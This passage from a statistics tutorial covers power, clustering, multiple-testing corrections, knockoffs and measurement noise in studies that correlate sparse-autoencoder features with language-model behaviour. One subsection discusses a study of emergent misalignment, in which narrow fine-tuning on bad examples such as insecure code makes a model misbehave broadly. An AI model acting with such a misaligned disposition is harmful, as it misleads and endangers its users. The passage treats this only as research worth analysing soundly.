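| 100 responses of 200 tokens | 20,000 | 60.7 | 329 | 0.15 |
| 500 responses of 20 tokens | 10,000 | 6.7 | 1,493 | 0.07 |

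Making the responses ten times longer barely increases the effective sample size. Real responses also differ in length, which reduces it. For unequal groups, Cameron and Miller replace m − 1 with (variance of the group sizes)/(mean size) + (mean size) − 1. If the responses average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 150, the effective sample size drops from 165 to 106 and the smallest detectable correlation rises to 0.27.

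The same problem occurs outside interpretability. In *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity*, Cerulli, Tessa and colleagues (2026) collected 2.2 million tokens in nearly 57,000 Reddit comments and found that no dark personality trait significantly predicted how toxic a person's comments were. But the comments came from 114 users, each with one score per trait, so the study had 114 observations, and the smallest correlation it could reliably detect was 0.26.

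#### When both measures change from token to token

Some studies compare a feature with another token-level measure, such as how improbable each token was under the model. Neither measure then has an ICC of 1, but neighbouring tokens usually resemble each other more than distant ones do, which a single ICC does not capture. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain recordings. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, point out that such resemblance over time biases the standard error of r and stops Fisher's transformation from stabilising the variance.

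The correction has the same form as before. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* gives a formula that multiplies the two measures' autocorrelations at each distance and sums the products. If each measure has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring tokens, 0.81 between tokens two apart, and so on, the variance inflation is about 9.5, and 10,000 tokens count as roughly 1,050 independent observations.

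### The 400 prompts as 40 templates

So far the 400 prompts in the doubt-feature example have counted as independent. Suppose instead that the researcher wrote 10 paraphrases of each of 40 templates, and that the feature's activation and the error score each have an ICC of 0.5 within templates. The variance inflation is 1 + 9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3.25, so the effective sample size is 400/3.25 ≈ 123. The detectable correlation therefore rises from 0.14 to 0.25.

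The observed r is still 0.06, but its interval widens from (−0.04, 0.16) to about (−0.12, 0.23), and p rises from 0.23 to 0.51. A true correlation of 0.2, which the first interval excluded, is now compatible with the data.

The ICC of 0.5 is an assumption, but some evidence exists on realistic values for an error score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared standard errors with and without a correction for grouping on real benchmarks. For MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics questions, each in 10 languages, the correction made the standard error of the average score 1.88 times larger. Under the design effect formula, that ratio implies an ICC of about 0.28 for whether a model gets a question right. Paraphrases in one language are probably more alike than translations, so their ICC may be higher. With 0.28 for the error score and 0.5 for the feature, the effective sample size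 would be 177 and the detectable correlation 0.21.

Averaging is less clearly appropriate here than it was for the tokens, because both measures vary within a template. Across the 400 prompts, the measures may be related at two levels. Between templates, the feature may be more active on questions that the model tends to get wrong. Within a template, it may be more active on the wordings that lead to wrong answers. If the correlation is equally strong at both levels, averaging discards useful data and raises the smallest detectable correlation to 0.43, the value for 40 observations. If the measures are related only between templates, averaging loses no useful information.

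A researcher who cares about the wordings can compute one correlation per group. This worked well in a study of 20 chains of thought (the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers). Each response had two matrices describing how strongly its sentences influenced one another, one based on the model's token probabilities and the other on the text. Each matrix had between 1,000 and 40,000 entries, so pooling them all would have given over 100,000 data points and a tiny p-value. The researchers instead computed the correlation between the two matrices for each response, then reported the average and the number that were positive, which was 18 of 20. If each sign were a coin toss, a split at least that lopsided would have a probability of about 0.0004. Pooling could make even an 11 to 9 split look decisive, although that split would be no evidence at all.

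This remedy works only if both measures vary within a group. A correctness label is constant within a response, so a within-response correlation can't be computed, and averaging is the only one of the two remedies that can be used.

### A null finding that lost its bound

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a case in which the unit of analysis changed what a null finding could show. Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Nadaf studied a small set of directions in one model's activations that appears to carry this misbehaviour. In one experiment, Nadaf tested whether an edit to the weights could remove the misaligned disposition without removing the model's ability to portray a bad character, for example by quoting a villain.

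The experiment measured how far the edit lowered the model's scores for preferring misaligned answers over aligned ones (195 rows of test data) and for portraying a bad author (120 rows). If the disposition were separable, the first score should fall more than the second. The difference was −0.23, opposite to the prediction, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.35 and p = 0.43. This is a difference between averages, not a correlation, but related observations distort both in the same way.

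Nadaf had decided in advance that effects within ±0.4 standard deviations were too small to matter. The interval ran from −0.33 to 0.14 standard deviations, which is inside that range. This would make the result a bounded null, meaning a null finding whose interval also excludes every effect large enough to matter.

The 195 rows came from only 75 distinct prompts, each with two or three alternative aligned answers, and the 120 rows came from 24 items, each under five framings. The paper treats the prompt as its unit elsewhere, and when Nadaf recomputed the result that way, the interval no longer fitted inside the band. The margin had been thin, because the minimum detectable effect was 0.335 standard deviations and a standard error one-fifth larger was enough to raise it above 0.4.

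Nadaf acknowledges this and concludes that the experiment establishes "an absence, not a bounded absence". Even "absence" is too strong for a result with p = 0.43 and no bound. The paper's other description, "a failure to reject with no equivalence bound attached", is accurate.

The choice of unit also affected a positive result. Nadaf found that preventing the fine-tuning from changing certain directions in the weights reduced misalignment. The p-value was 0.033 when Nadaf counted rows and 0.052 when he counted prompts, although the estimated effect was larger with prompts. The two counts differed most in a set of 5,200 judged answers to 8 questions.

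### When each observation is a model

If a study asks whether models with some internal property also behave in some way, each model is one observation. Testing 15 models on 1,000 prompts each gives 15,000 rows, but n is still 15 and the smallest detectable correlation is still 0.67. The extra prompts only make each model's score more precise. Miller makes a similar point about sampling several answers to one question. In an example with yes-or-no scoring, four answers per question halve the variance of the average score. More answers can remove at most two-thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test.

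Running one regression on all the rows and correcting for grouping is risky with so few models. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, tests at a nominal 5% level have false-positive rates of 8% to 12% with panels of 11 to 20 models. It credits Cameron and Miller with a minimum of about 50 groups, but they say that "few" can mean fewer than 20 or fewer than 50, depending on the data. A plain correlation with one score per model avoids this problem because Fisher's formula already uses the small n, but it still assumes that the models are independent.

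Models in a correlation study usually aren't independent observations. Developers release models in families that share training data, architecture and methods, and many published models are fine-tuned from the same base model. Suppose 32 models, as many as in the grammar-probing study, consisted of eight families of four, with an ICC of 0.7 for both measures. The variance inflation would be 1 + 3 × 0.49 = 2.47 and the effective sample size 13, which raises the detectable correlation from 0.48 to 0.71. This example is hypothetical, and real families are less clearly separated because models from different developers also share training data.

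Nadaf raises the same concern about an earlier finding that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets shift in nearly the same direction. Those models all started from one released checkpoint, so they are independent across datasets but not across base models. Their agreement is good evidence about that checkpoint but weak evidence about language models in general.

If probe accuracy and benchmark scores both rise with model size, they will correlate across models even if nothing else connects them. Adding more models doesn't remove this correlation, because it is a real effect of size. Comparing models of similar size helps, but it leaves fewer models to compare.

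### What each unit lets a researcher generalise to

The right unit depends on the population the conclusion is about. *GYROval* cites the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues for the view that the unit depends on how the researcher drew the sample and assigned treatments, not merely on whether members of a group resemble each other.

| Treated as independent draws | Population the result describes |
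|---|---|
| Tokens within 50 responses | Other tokens from those same 50 responses |
| Responses to one prompt | Other responses this model might give to that prompt |
| Paraphrases within 40 templates | Other wordings of those 40 templates |
| Templates | Other templates written in the same way, for this model |
| Models | Other models chosen in the same way |

The first population is almost never of interest, but the third can be. If a product uses only these 40 templates, the researcher can treat them as fixed and does not need to generalise to others. To claim that the feature tracks doubt in general, though, the researcher has to treat the templates as a sample of all the questions people might ask, and then having only 40 templates limits the evidence. No number of templates would show that a similar feature in another model behaves the same way.

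### Tests that respect the groups

Averaging the measurements within each group is the simplest remedy and often works as well as any other. *Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience* (McNabb and Murayama, 2021) compares it with mixed models, which analyse all the measurements at once and estimate the variation between groups and within them separately. When the groups are the same size, the two approaches give the same test. In one simulated dataset of 12 groups with 10 measurements each, both gave t = 2.68 and p = 0.023.

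Earlier papers claimed that averaging could lose up to 40% of a test's power. McNabb and Murayama traced the apparent loss to the mixed-model test in those papers, which gave too many false positives when there were few groups. Mixed models also failed to fit properly in over 20% of McNabb and Murayama's simulations with small samples and an ICC of 0.1. They are more useful when group sizes differ a lot or the groupings cross, as when every template appears with every topic.

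A clustered bootstrap resamples whole groups. For the doubt feature, each resample would consist of 40 templates with all 10 paraphrases of each, instead of 400 single prompts. Resampling single prompts would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups this way.

A permutation test must also keep groups together. With a label for each response, the researcher shuffles the labels among the 50 responses, so that all tokens in a response get the same label. With the templates, the researcher moves each block of 10 error scores as a unit. If the analysis gives one correlation or one difference per group, the equivalent test randomly flips the signs of the group values, as Nadaf did for most results. The number of groups limits how small p can be. With 8 questions, there are only 256 sign patterns,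 so a two-sided p cannot go below 2/256, or 0.008.

All of these methods work poorly when there are few groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested intervals for a model's average score on simulated groups of questions, and only a Bayesian method that modeled the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. The test suited that method, because the simulated data also came from a grouped model. MacKinnon (2026), in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, reviews the standard corrections for regression and concludes that some typically perform much better than others but none is reliable in every case. A researcher who can still collect data should therefore write more templates before adding paraphrases. With 400 templates and one prompt from each, the doubt-feature study would need no correction for paraphrases and could again detect a correlation of 0.14.

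## Screening thousands of features at once

Every minimum detectable correlation so far has been for a single test that the researcher planned before seeing the data. An SAE makes it easy to run thousands of tests. Suppose the doubt feature is one of 16,384 in its SAE, and the researcher correlates all of them with the error score on the same 400 independent prompts, with no shared templates. If none of the features is related to error, about 820 will still be significant at α = 0.05, and about 3,800 will have a correlation of at least 0.06 in absolute value.

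### The largest correlation that chance produces

A researcher who screens many features usually looks first at the one with the highest correlation, so the useful comparison is with the highest correlation that chance would produce across the whole screen. With 100 prompts and one unrelated feature, |r| exceeds 0.20 in only 5% of samples. With 10,000 unrelated features that are independent of one another, the largest |r| is most often near 0.38 and falls between 0.35 and 0.44 in 90% of screens. In a single test on 100 prompts, r = 0.38 has a p-value of about 0.0001, but 10,000 tests produce about one p-value that small by chance.

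Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, turned this into a geometry problem. Take a feature's values on n prompts, subtract their mean and rescale them, and they become an arrow of length 1. The correlation between two measures is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. If the error score is normally distributed and unrelated to the features, its arrow points in a random direction, and the question is how close a random arrow comes to the nearest of m fixed ones. Zhang proved that, when m is large, the largest |r| is unlikely to be much above

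√(1 − m^(−2/(n − 2)))

This gives 0.41 for 10,000 features on 100 prompts, and 0.22 for 16,384 features on 400. The bound holds for any feature distributions and any correlations between features. But it is a limit for large m, so the largest |r| can exceed it, and with 10,000 independent features it exceeds 0.41 in about one screen in six.

Chance correlations can be even larger when the researcher combines features. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, studied the highest correlation that any combination of s predictors from a large pool of m can reach with an outcome unrelated to all of them. For independent predictors and a large sample size n, they showed that n times the square of this correlation behaves like the sum of the s largest among m squared standard normal values. With 16,384 features and 400 prompts, the best single feature would reach a correlation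 of about 0.20 by chance, and the best combination of five would reach more than 0.4.

Fan and colleagues' example from real data is more extreme. From 47,292 measurements of gene activity in 90 people, a standard selection method picked 25 to predict the activity of another gene, and the fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones. They asked whether this was better than chance, and it may not be. If all 47,292 measurements were independent noise, picking 25 one at a time, each to fit whatever the earlier ones had missed, would usually give a correlation above 0.92. A probe built on a handful of features from a screen can also fit well by chance, so only its performance on fresh prompts counts as evidence.

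### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. For independent tests at α = 0.05 with no real correlations, it is 40% for 10 tests and over 99% for 100.

The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, m, and uses the result as the significance threshold for every test. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. So if each of the m tests has a false-positive rate of α/m, the probability of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, is at most α. This holds whether or not the features are correlated, but the correction is stricter than necessary when many are near-duplicates.

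Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer results:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its cut-off, and declare all the earlier ones significant.

Holm's correction has a useful advantage over Bonferroni's with five tests, but a negligible one with thousands. After 100 significant results out of 16,384 tests, Holm's cut-off is only 0.6% higher than Bonferroni's.

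Avoiding even one false positive is a demanding goal for a screen whose purpose is to produce leads. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps it at or below a target q:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the k-th smallest the cut-off kq/m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is at or below its cut-off.
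4. Declare the k smallest p-values significant, including any that were above their own cut-offs.

The cut-off comes from estimating the share of false positives. If all m features were unrelated to the outcome, about m × t of them would have p-values below t. If k features have p-values below t, the fraction of them that are false positives is therefore roughly m × t/k, which is at most q when t is at most kq/m.

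For five tests with α and q both at 0.05, the three methods give different answers:

| p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| **Significant results** | **1** | **3** | **4** |

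The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and some forms of dependence, but not all. It limits the average proportion of false positives over repetitions of the whole study, so a single list of 100 features at q = 0.05 may contain no false positives or 15.

With 16,384 features, the Bonferroni cut-off is a p-value of 0.000003. Fisher's approximation is least reliable that far into the tail, especially for features that are zero on most prompts. A permutation test avoids this problem if the researcher records only the largest of the 16,384 values of |r| in each shuffle. After a thousand shuffles, the value exceeded by 5% of these maxima serves as a cut-off that controls the family-wise error rate. This cut-off automatically accounts for correlations between features and for their unusual distributions.

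### What the correction does to the detectable correlation

The formula for the minimum detectable correlation needs one change. The 1.96 in it came from α = 0.05, and α = 0.05/16,384 replaces it with 4.67:

minimum detectable ρ = tanh[(4.67 + 0.84)/√397] ≈ 0.27

A feature's true correlation must therefore be at least 0.27 for the screen to have an 80% chance of finding it, compared with 0.14 for a single test. The table shows how the required correlation changes with the number of features, for 400 prompts and the Bonferroni correction.

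| Features tested | Smallest r that is significant | Minimum detectable correlation | Data needed, relative to one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 2.4 times |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 3.1 times |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 3.7 times |
| 16,384 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 3.9 times |
| 1,000,000 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 5.0 times |

Screening 10,000 features takes only about 3.7 times as many prompts as testing one (last column), because the tail of a normal distribution falls so steeply that a small rise in the cut-off removes most of the extra false positives. The doubt study would need about 1,540 prompts to detect a correlation of 0.14 anywhere among its 16,384 features. For the same reason, removing near-duplicate features before the screen helps little. Halving the number of features lowers the smallest detectable correlation only from 0.270 to 0.263.

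None of this applies to a feature that the researcher named before anyone saw the data. If the doubt feature was named this way, its correlation can be tested at α = 0.05, even though the same script also computed 16,383 others. But if the researcher found the feature through the screen, the cut-off is 0.23, and r = 0.06 is far below it.

The power lost by correcting for many tests is a bigger problem when each observation is a model. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, gave 79 language models the same 80 prompts and scored each response, not the models' internals, for seven kinds of imagination and nine kinds of hallucination. They simulated 10,000 datasets to find what correlations a panel of 79 models could detect. A single test had 80% power to detect a correlation of 0.31. With a Bonferroni correction for the 63 pairs of scores, the correlation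 had to be 0.45 for the same power. Fisher's formula gives the same two numbers.

They computed every pair under three versions of the scoring, for a total of 189 correlations, and used Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% to decide which counted as results. Twenty-three correlations passed both before and after adjustment for shared scoring components and for general ability, and 22 of them were negative. This count overstates the evidence a little because the three versions score the same responses. The 23 results come from ten distinct pairs, nine of them negative.

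The one positive correlation was 0.27, which Tang and colleagues call a threshold artifact. They may be right, since a 5% rate allows about one false positive among 23 results, and this result had the weakest evidence. But it passed the same rule as the others, and they decided to discount it after seeing its sign. Testing it on new models would settle the matter better. The pairs that did not pass are also less informative than they look, because a true correlation of 0.3 between two of the scores could easily have gone undetected.

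### Power when the cut-off depends on the results

The Bonferroni cut-off depends only on the number of tests, but the Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off also depends on how many features turn out significant, and therefore on how many carry signal. If only one of the 16,384 features is significant, it had to meet the Bonferroni cut-off. If 100 are significant, the p-value cut-off is 100 times higher, and the smallest significant r falls from 0.23 to 0.18.

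The effect on power is large. Suppose some of the features have a true correlation of 0.2 with the error score, and all the rest have none. A standard large-sample approximation for independent features then gives the following chances of finding any one of the real ones with 400 prompts:

| Method | Features with a true correlation of 0.2 | Chance of finding each one |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, α = 0.05 | any number | 27% |
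| Benjamini-Hochberg, q = 0.05 | 10 | 37% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, q = 0.05 | 164 (1%) | 68% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, q = 0.05 | 1,638 (10%) | 89% |

A screen of thousands of features has no single minimum detectable correlation, and because real features are correlated with one another, a researcher has to simulate its power. Cerulli and colleagues did this for the exploratory part of their study of 114 Reddit users. They generated datasets in which a quarter of the correlations were 0.3 and the rest were zero, ran the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure on each, and repeated this 1,000 times. The procedure detected 79% to 80% of the nonzero correlations. The study's smaller families of tests, corrected with Bonferroni, had 80% power to detect correlations of 0.31 to 0.34.

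Their 80% recovery figure depends heavily on the assumption that a quarter of the correlations are real. If only 1% were real, recovery at a 5% target would drop to about 30%, by the same approximation as in the table. Nobody knows the true share before running the screen, so this kind of power analysis should report results for several shares, including a low one if the researcher intends to draw conclusions from finding nothing.

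### Knockoffs

A correlation screen treats each feature separately. If two features nearly always activate together and only one has anything to do with the outcome, both will correlate with it. Model-X knockoffs are a way to look for features that carry information beyond what the others provide, while controlling the false discovery rate. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied them to an SAE. The method has four steps:

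1. For each feature, generate an artificial partner, the knockoff, without looking at the outcome. The knockoffs must imitate the features so well that swapping any feature with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of the whole set unchanged.
2. Fit one model that predicts the outcome from all the features and all the knockoffs together. Enkhbayar used a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero.
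3. For each feature, compute W, the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's coefficient.
4. Find the smallest threshold τ at which (1 + the number of features with W ≤ −τ)/(the number with W ≥ τ) is at most q, and select the features with W ≥ τ.

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W below −τ therefore estimates the number of useless features with W above τ, and the procedure doesn't need p-values.

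Because of the 1 in the numerator, the ratio is 1 divided by the number of features selected even when no feature falls below −τ. The method must therefore select at least 1/q features or none. The minimum is ten features at a target of 10% and 20 at 5%. If only three features track a model's doubt, knockoffs will most likely give a null result however many prompts the researcher collects.

Enkhbayar used Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, and an SAE with 32,768 features on one of its layers. The outcome was whether each of 4,096 sentences from movie reviews was positive or negative. The method needs more observations than features, so he kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. At a 10% target, the procedure selected 129 of them.

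The guarantee behind that number depends on step 1, and the knockoffs here came from a Gaussian distribution with the same means and nearly the same covariances as the features. This Gaussian stand-in is acknowledged in the abstract, but according to the introduction, the method makes no assumption of normality. The assumption matters a great deal for SAE features. Two of the ten features with the highest W were active on only 5% to 7% of the sentences. A Gaussian knockoff of such a feature is nonzero on every sentence and negative on many, so it is easy to tell apart from the original, and W may no longer be equally likely to be positive or negative. The actual false discovery rate could be well above or below 10%.

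Enkhbayar also concludes that about 75% of the features he examined carry no signal relevant to the task, which mistakes "not significant" for "no effect". A feature can miss the threshold because its contribution is small, or because another feature carries the same information and has the larger coefficient. A plain correlation screen would have been a strong alternative for finding only which features correlate with sentiment. With 512 features and 4,096 sentences, it could detect correlations as small as 0.07 after Bonferroni correction, and it doesn't require imitating the features' joint distribution.

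### Features that are active on few prompts

Keeping the 512 most active features leaves out nearly all the rare ones, which are a problem for any correlation screen. Suppose a model gets half of all prompts wrong, including every prompt in the 1% where a particular feature is active. The feature never raises a false alarm, but it is inactive on 98% of the errors, so its correlation with error is low.

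Let f be the share of prompts on which the feature is active, and score both measures as 0 or 1. Their covariance is f − f/2 = f/2. The standard deviations are √(f(1 − f)) for the feature and ½ for the label. Dividing the covariance by both gives:

highest possible ρ = √[f / (1 − f)]

A feature that is active 1% of the time can have a correlation of at most 0.10 with a balanced label, and the limit is lower if its activation also varies in strength from prompt to prompt. Most of the GPT-2 features in Cho and colleagues' study were active between 1% and 10% of the time, so their highest possible correlations were between 0.10 and 0.33.

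With 400 prompts, a screen of 10,000 features can detect correlations down to about 0.26, so it will almost certainly miss a feature that is active on 1% of prompts, even if the model makes an error every time it is active. Fisher's formula gives about 2,900 prompts for an 80% chance of finding such a feature. An exact test on the counts needs about 2,300, which give an 80% chance that the feature is active on at least 19 prompts. If it is active on 19 and all 19 are errors, the two-sided p-value is 2/2¹⁹, or 0.000004, which is just low enough to pass the correction for 10,000 tests. With 400 prompts, the feature would be active on about four, and four errors out of four give a p-value of 0.125, which would not be significant even in a single test.

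Running more random prompts is a wasteful way to reach 19 activations. A better way is to run the model over a large body of unlabelled text, collect prompts on which the feature is active, and check the model's answers only on those and on a comparison group. The error rate when the feature is active still describes the original population, although the correlation in this sample does not.

Before the screen, a researcher can also drop every feature that is active on fewer than, say, 20 prompts. This doesn't create false positives because the choice doesn't use the error scores. The screen then provides no evidence about the dropped features, and the write-up should include how many there were.

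### Why selected correlations are too high

Features that pass a screen have, on average, lower true correlations than their measured correlations. A feature passes only if its measured r is high, which can happen because its true correlation is high or because chance raised r. Among the features that pass, chance has raised r more often than it has lowered it.

A feature whose true correlation with error is 0.15 has about a 5% chance of passing the screen of 16,384 features on 400 prompts, which requires an r of at least 0.23. In the samples where it passes, r averages 0.25, so the researcher would report a correlation that is, on average, two-thirds higher than the true one. The exaggeration comes entirely from reporting only the samples in which r was high.

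Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, proposed that researchers calculate this exaggeration for a plausible true effect, along with the probability that a significant result has the wrong sign. The exaggeration can be serious even without a screen. For example, in a single test on 400 prompts with a true correlation of 0.05, significant positive results average 0.12, about two and a half times the true value. The exaggeration is worse when power is lower, because a weak effect reaches significance only when chance greatly inflates the estimate.

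Brain imaging researchers had this problem on a large scale. They had long correlated features of people's brains with their abilities or symptoms, often in small samples. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek et al., 2022) used data on about 50,000 people to test how sample size affects the results of such studies. The associations were smaller than earlier work had suggested, and studies of the usual size produced inflated correlations that often failed to replicate. The median imaging study had about 25 participants. With 25 people, r must be at least 0.40 to be significant in a single test, so a study of that size can only report large correlations, even when the true ones are small. Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake, but they can correct it by adding prompts, which cost much less than brain scans.

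Measuring the selected features again on prompts that weren't used to select them removes the exaggeration caused by selection, because chance is then as likely to push each r down as up. For the feature with a true correlation of 0.15, the second r would average 0.15. The researcher also has to correct for multiple comparisons only among the features measured again. With 20 of them and 400 new prompts, the smallest detectable correlation is 0.19 instead of 0.27. The new prompts must be independent of the old ones, so new paraphrases of the same templates are not enough.

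Splitting the data this way has a price. Suppose the researcher has 800 prompts and a feature has a true correlation of 0.2. A single screen on all 800 has an 85% chance of finding it. If the researcher instead uses 400 prompts to pick the top 100 features and the other 400 to test them with a Bonferroni correction, the chance drops to about 64%. In genetics, a second stage can save money because laboratories can measure only the selected genes. That saving mostly disappears with an SAE, which computes every feature on every prompt anyway. Someone who mainly wants to know whether any feature passes should therefore use all the data at once. Someone who wants to report how strong the correlation is needs a fresh sample, at least when power is low. (With 800 prompts and a true correlation of 0.2, the results that pass average 0.21, which is hardly an exaggeration.)

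### Real correlations in random networks

A fresh sample exposes chance findings, but it doesn't rule out real correlations that have little to do with what the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a well-known 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal was related to the photographs, because it tested a great many spots without correcting for their number.

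Their own demonstration used BERT, an older language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components of these activations (the directions along which they vary most) correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05. A probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences.

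The two findings probably have different causes. The paper mentions no correction for the number of components, so some of the correlations may be due to chance, like the salmon's, and would disappear with a correction or a new sample. The probe's success on held-out sentences is harder to explain by chance. A network with random weights still turns different words into different activations, and words such as "awful" and "wonderful" are related to sentiment. That relationship is real and, with enough sentences, would pass any correction for multiple tests, but it is a property of the reviews and would appear even if the network had learned nothing.

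To isolate what training adds, Méloux and colleagues repeat the whole analysis on 20 copies of the network with randomised weights. They compute the p-value by adding one to the number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one, then dividing by 21. An ordinary permutation test would shuffle the labels instead, which guards only against chance.

They tried this on probes for three properties:

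- **Sentiment, 1,000 sentences.** Every layer of trained BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks.
- **Parts of speech, 500 sentences.** Only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat a simple baseline.
- **The location of places, in a small Pythia model.** They kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the later layers. The final layers of the trained model did better than the randomised ones.

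The sentiment result is a null finding and needs the same care as any other. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer passes at the 0.05 level only if it beats all 20. With a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers, no layer could pass without at least 239 random networks. The experiment shows that much of the probe's accuracy doesn't depend on training, but training may still have added something, and the gap between trained and random networks grew in the later layers.

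The doubt feature could have a similar problem. If long prompts lead to more errors, and average activation depends on prompt length in almost any network, then average activation will correlate with errors even in an untrained network. A random baseline takes more work for an SAE than for a probe, because the researcher has to train a new SAE on each random network. The new SAE's features will not match the originals one to one, so the researcher has to compare summaries, such as the largest correlation in each screen. Even a correlation that clearly exceeds this baseline does not show that the feature has any causal effect on the errors.

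### What an empty screen rules out

Suppose the researcher screens 16,384 features on 400 prompts and none reaches the cut-off of 0.23. A feature with a true correlation of 0.31 would have stayed below the cut-off only 5% of the time, so the researcher can reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that at least one feature has a correlation of 0.31 or more with the error score. As with a single test, the detectable correlation (here 0.27) is not a bound on the true correlations.

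This claim covers all the features at once and needs no further correction for their number. If one feature had a true correlation of 0.31, there would be at most a 5% chance of no feature passing the cut-off, whatever the other features' true correlations. The researcher can get a slightly tighter bound by using the largest observed |r| instead of the cut-off. If the largest |r| was 0.20, which is typical when every true correlation is zero, the bound falls to 0.28.

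The upper bound of 0.31 is useless for rare features, because a feature active on 1% of prompts cannot have a correlation above 0.10 with a balanced label.

The bound also applies to one feature at a time, and many weak correlations can combine into a strong one. Suppose 200 features each have a true correlation of 0.05 with the error score and are uncorrelated with one another. Each explains 0.25% of the variance, so together they explain half of it, and the right weighted sum of them would have a correlation of 0.71 with error. The chance that even one of the 200 passes the screen is between 2% and 3%, so the screen would almost certainly find nothing, even though the SAE's features contain a great deal of information about the model's errors.

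A more direct test for this kind of signal is to train a probe on all the features at once and check how well it predicts the error score on new prompts. But 400 prompts are far too few for the probe to learn which 200 of the 16,384 features matter, so its failure would also be weak evidence that there is no signal.

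## Measurement problems that hide a real correlation

If another language model grades the answers in the doubt-feature study, it may give the same answer a different error score on a second run. The feature's mean activation is noisy too, because the model being studied could have worded its answer differently. Adding prompts makes r a more precise estimate of the correlation between these two measures, but it doesn't remove the noise in either one, so that correlation is usually still closer to zero than the correlation between the quantities the researcher cares about.

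### Spearman's attenuation formula

Suppose each recorded value is a true value plus a random error, and the errors are unrelated to the true values and to each other. The errors increase the variance of both measures but don't change their covariance on average, because they push the two measures in the same direction as often as in opposite directions. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so it shrinks toward zero.

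The amount depends on each measure's reliability, the share of its variance that is signal and not measurement noise. The psychologist Charles Spearman published the formula in 1904:

observed correlation = ρ × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Here ρ is the correlation between the noise-free quantities. Suppose ρ is 0.20 for the doubt feature, and the reliabilities are 0.6 for mean activation and 0.7 for the error score. The correlation between the recorded values is then 0.20 × √(0.6 × 0.7), or 0.13. With 400 independent prompts, measurement noise lowers power from 98% to about 74% and raises the smallest noise-free correlation the study can reliably detect from 0.14 to 0.22.

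With 40,000 prompts, the result would almost certainly be significant, but the confidence interval would run from about 0.12 to 0.14 and exclude the true value of 0.20. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) warn in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks* that psychologists who test many people with few trials each will have "high confidence in a greatly biased estimate". In their example, the true scores of 200 hypothetical people on two tasks have a correlation of 0.78. Adding a realistic amount of trial-to-trial noise lowers the correlation to 0.33.

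A larger sample can show that a correlation exists even when the measures are noisy. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, points out that any reliability above zero is enough for a significance test if the researcher can add enough observations. In his example, a comparison of two groups needs 42 people if the measure is perfect and 388 if its reliability is 0.10. Similarly, the doubt study would need about 960 prompts with the noisy measures to reach the 98% power that 400 prompts would give without noise. But even with more prompts, an upper bound on the noisy correlation is not an upper bound on the noise-free one.

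The formula fails when the two errors are related. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, analyse errors shared between measures and errors that grow with the value measured, both common in biology. Shared errors could easily occur here, because the activation and the error score come from the same answer. Suppose the model happens to write a long answer. The feature's mean activation may fall because there are more tokens to average over, while the grader has more text in which to find mistakes. The errors would then have a negative correlation, which adds a term to the formula:

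observed correlation = ρ × √(0.6 × 0.7) + error correlation × √(0.4 × 0.3)

With an error correlation of −0.3, the observed correlation is 0.13 − 0.10, or about 0.03. A study of 400 prompts would almost never detect it.

### Estimating reliability

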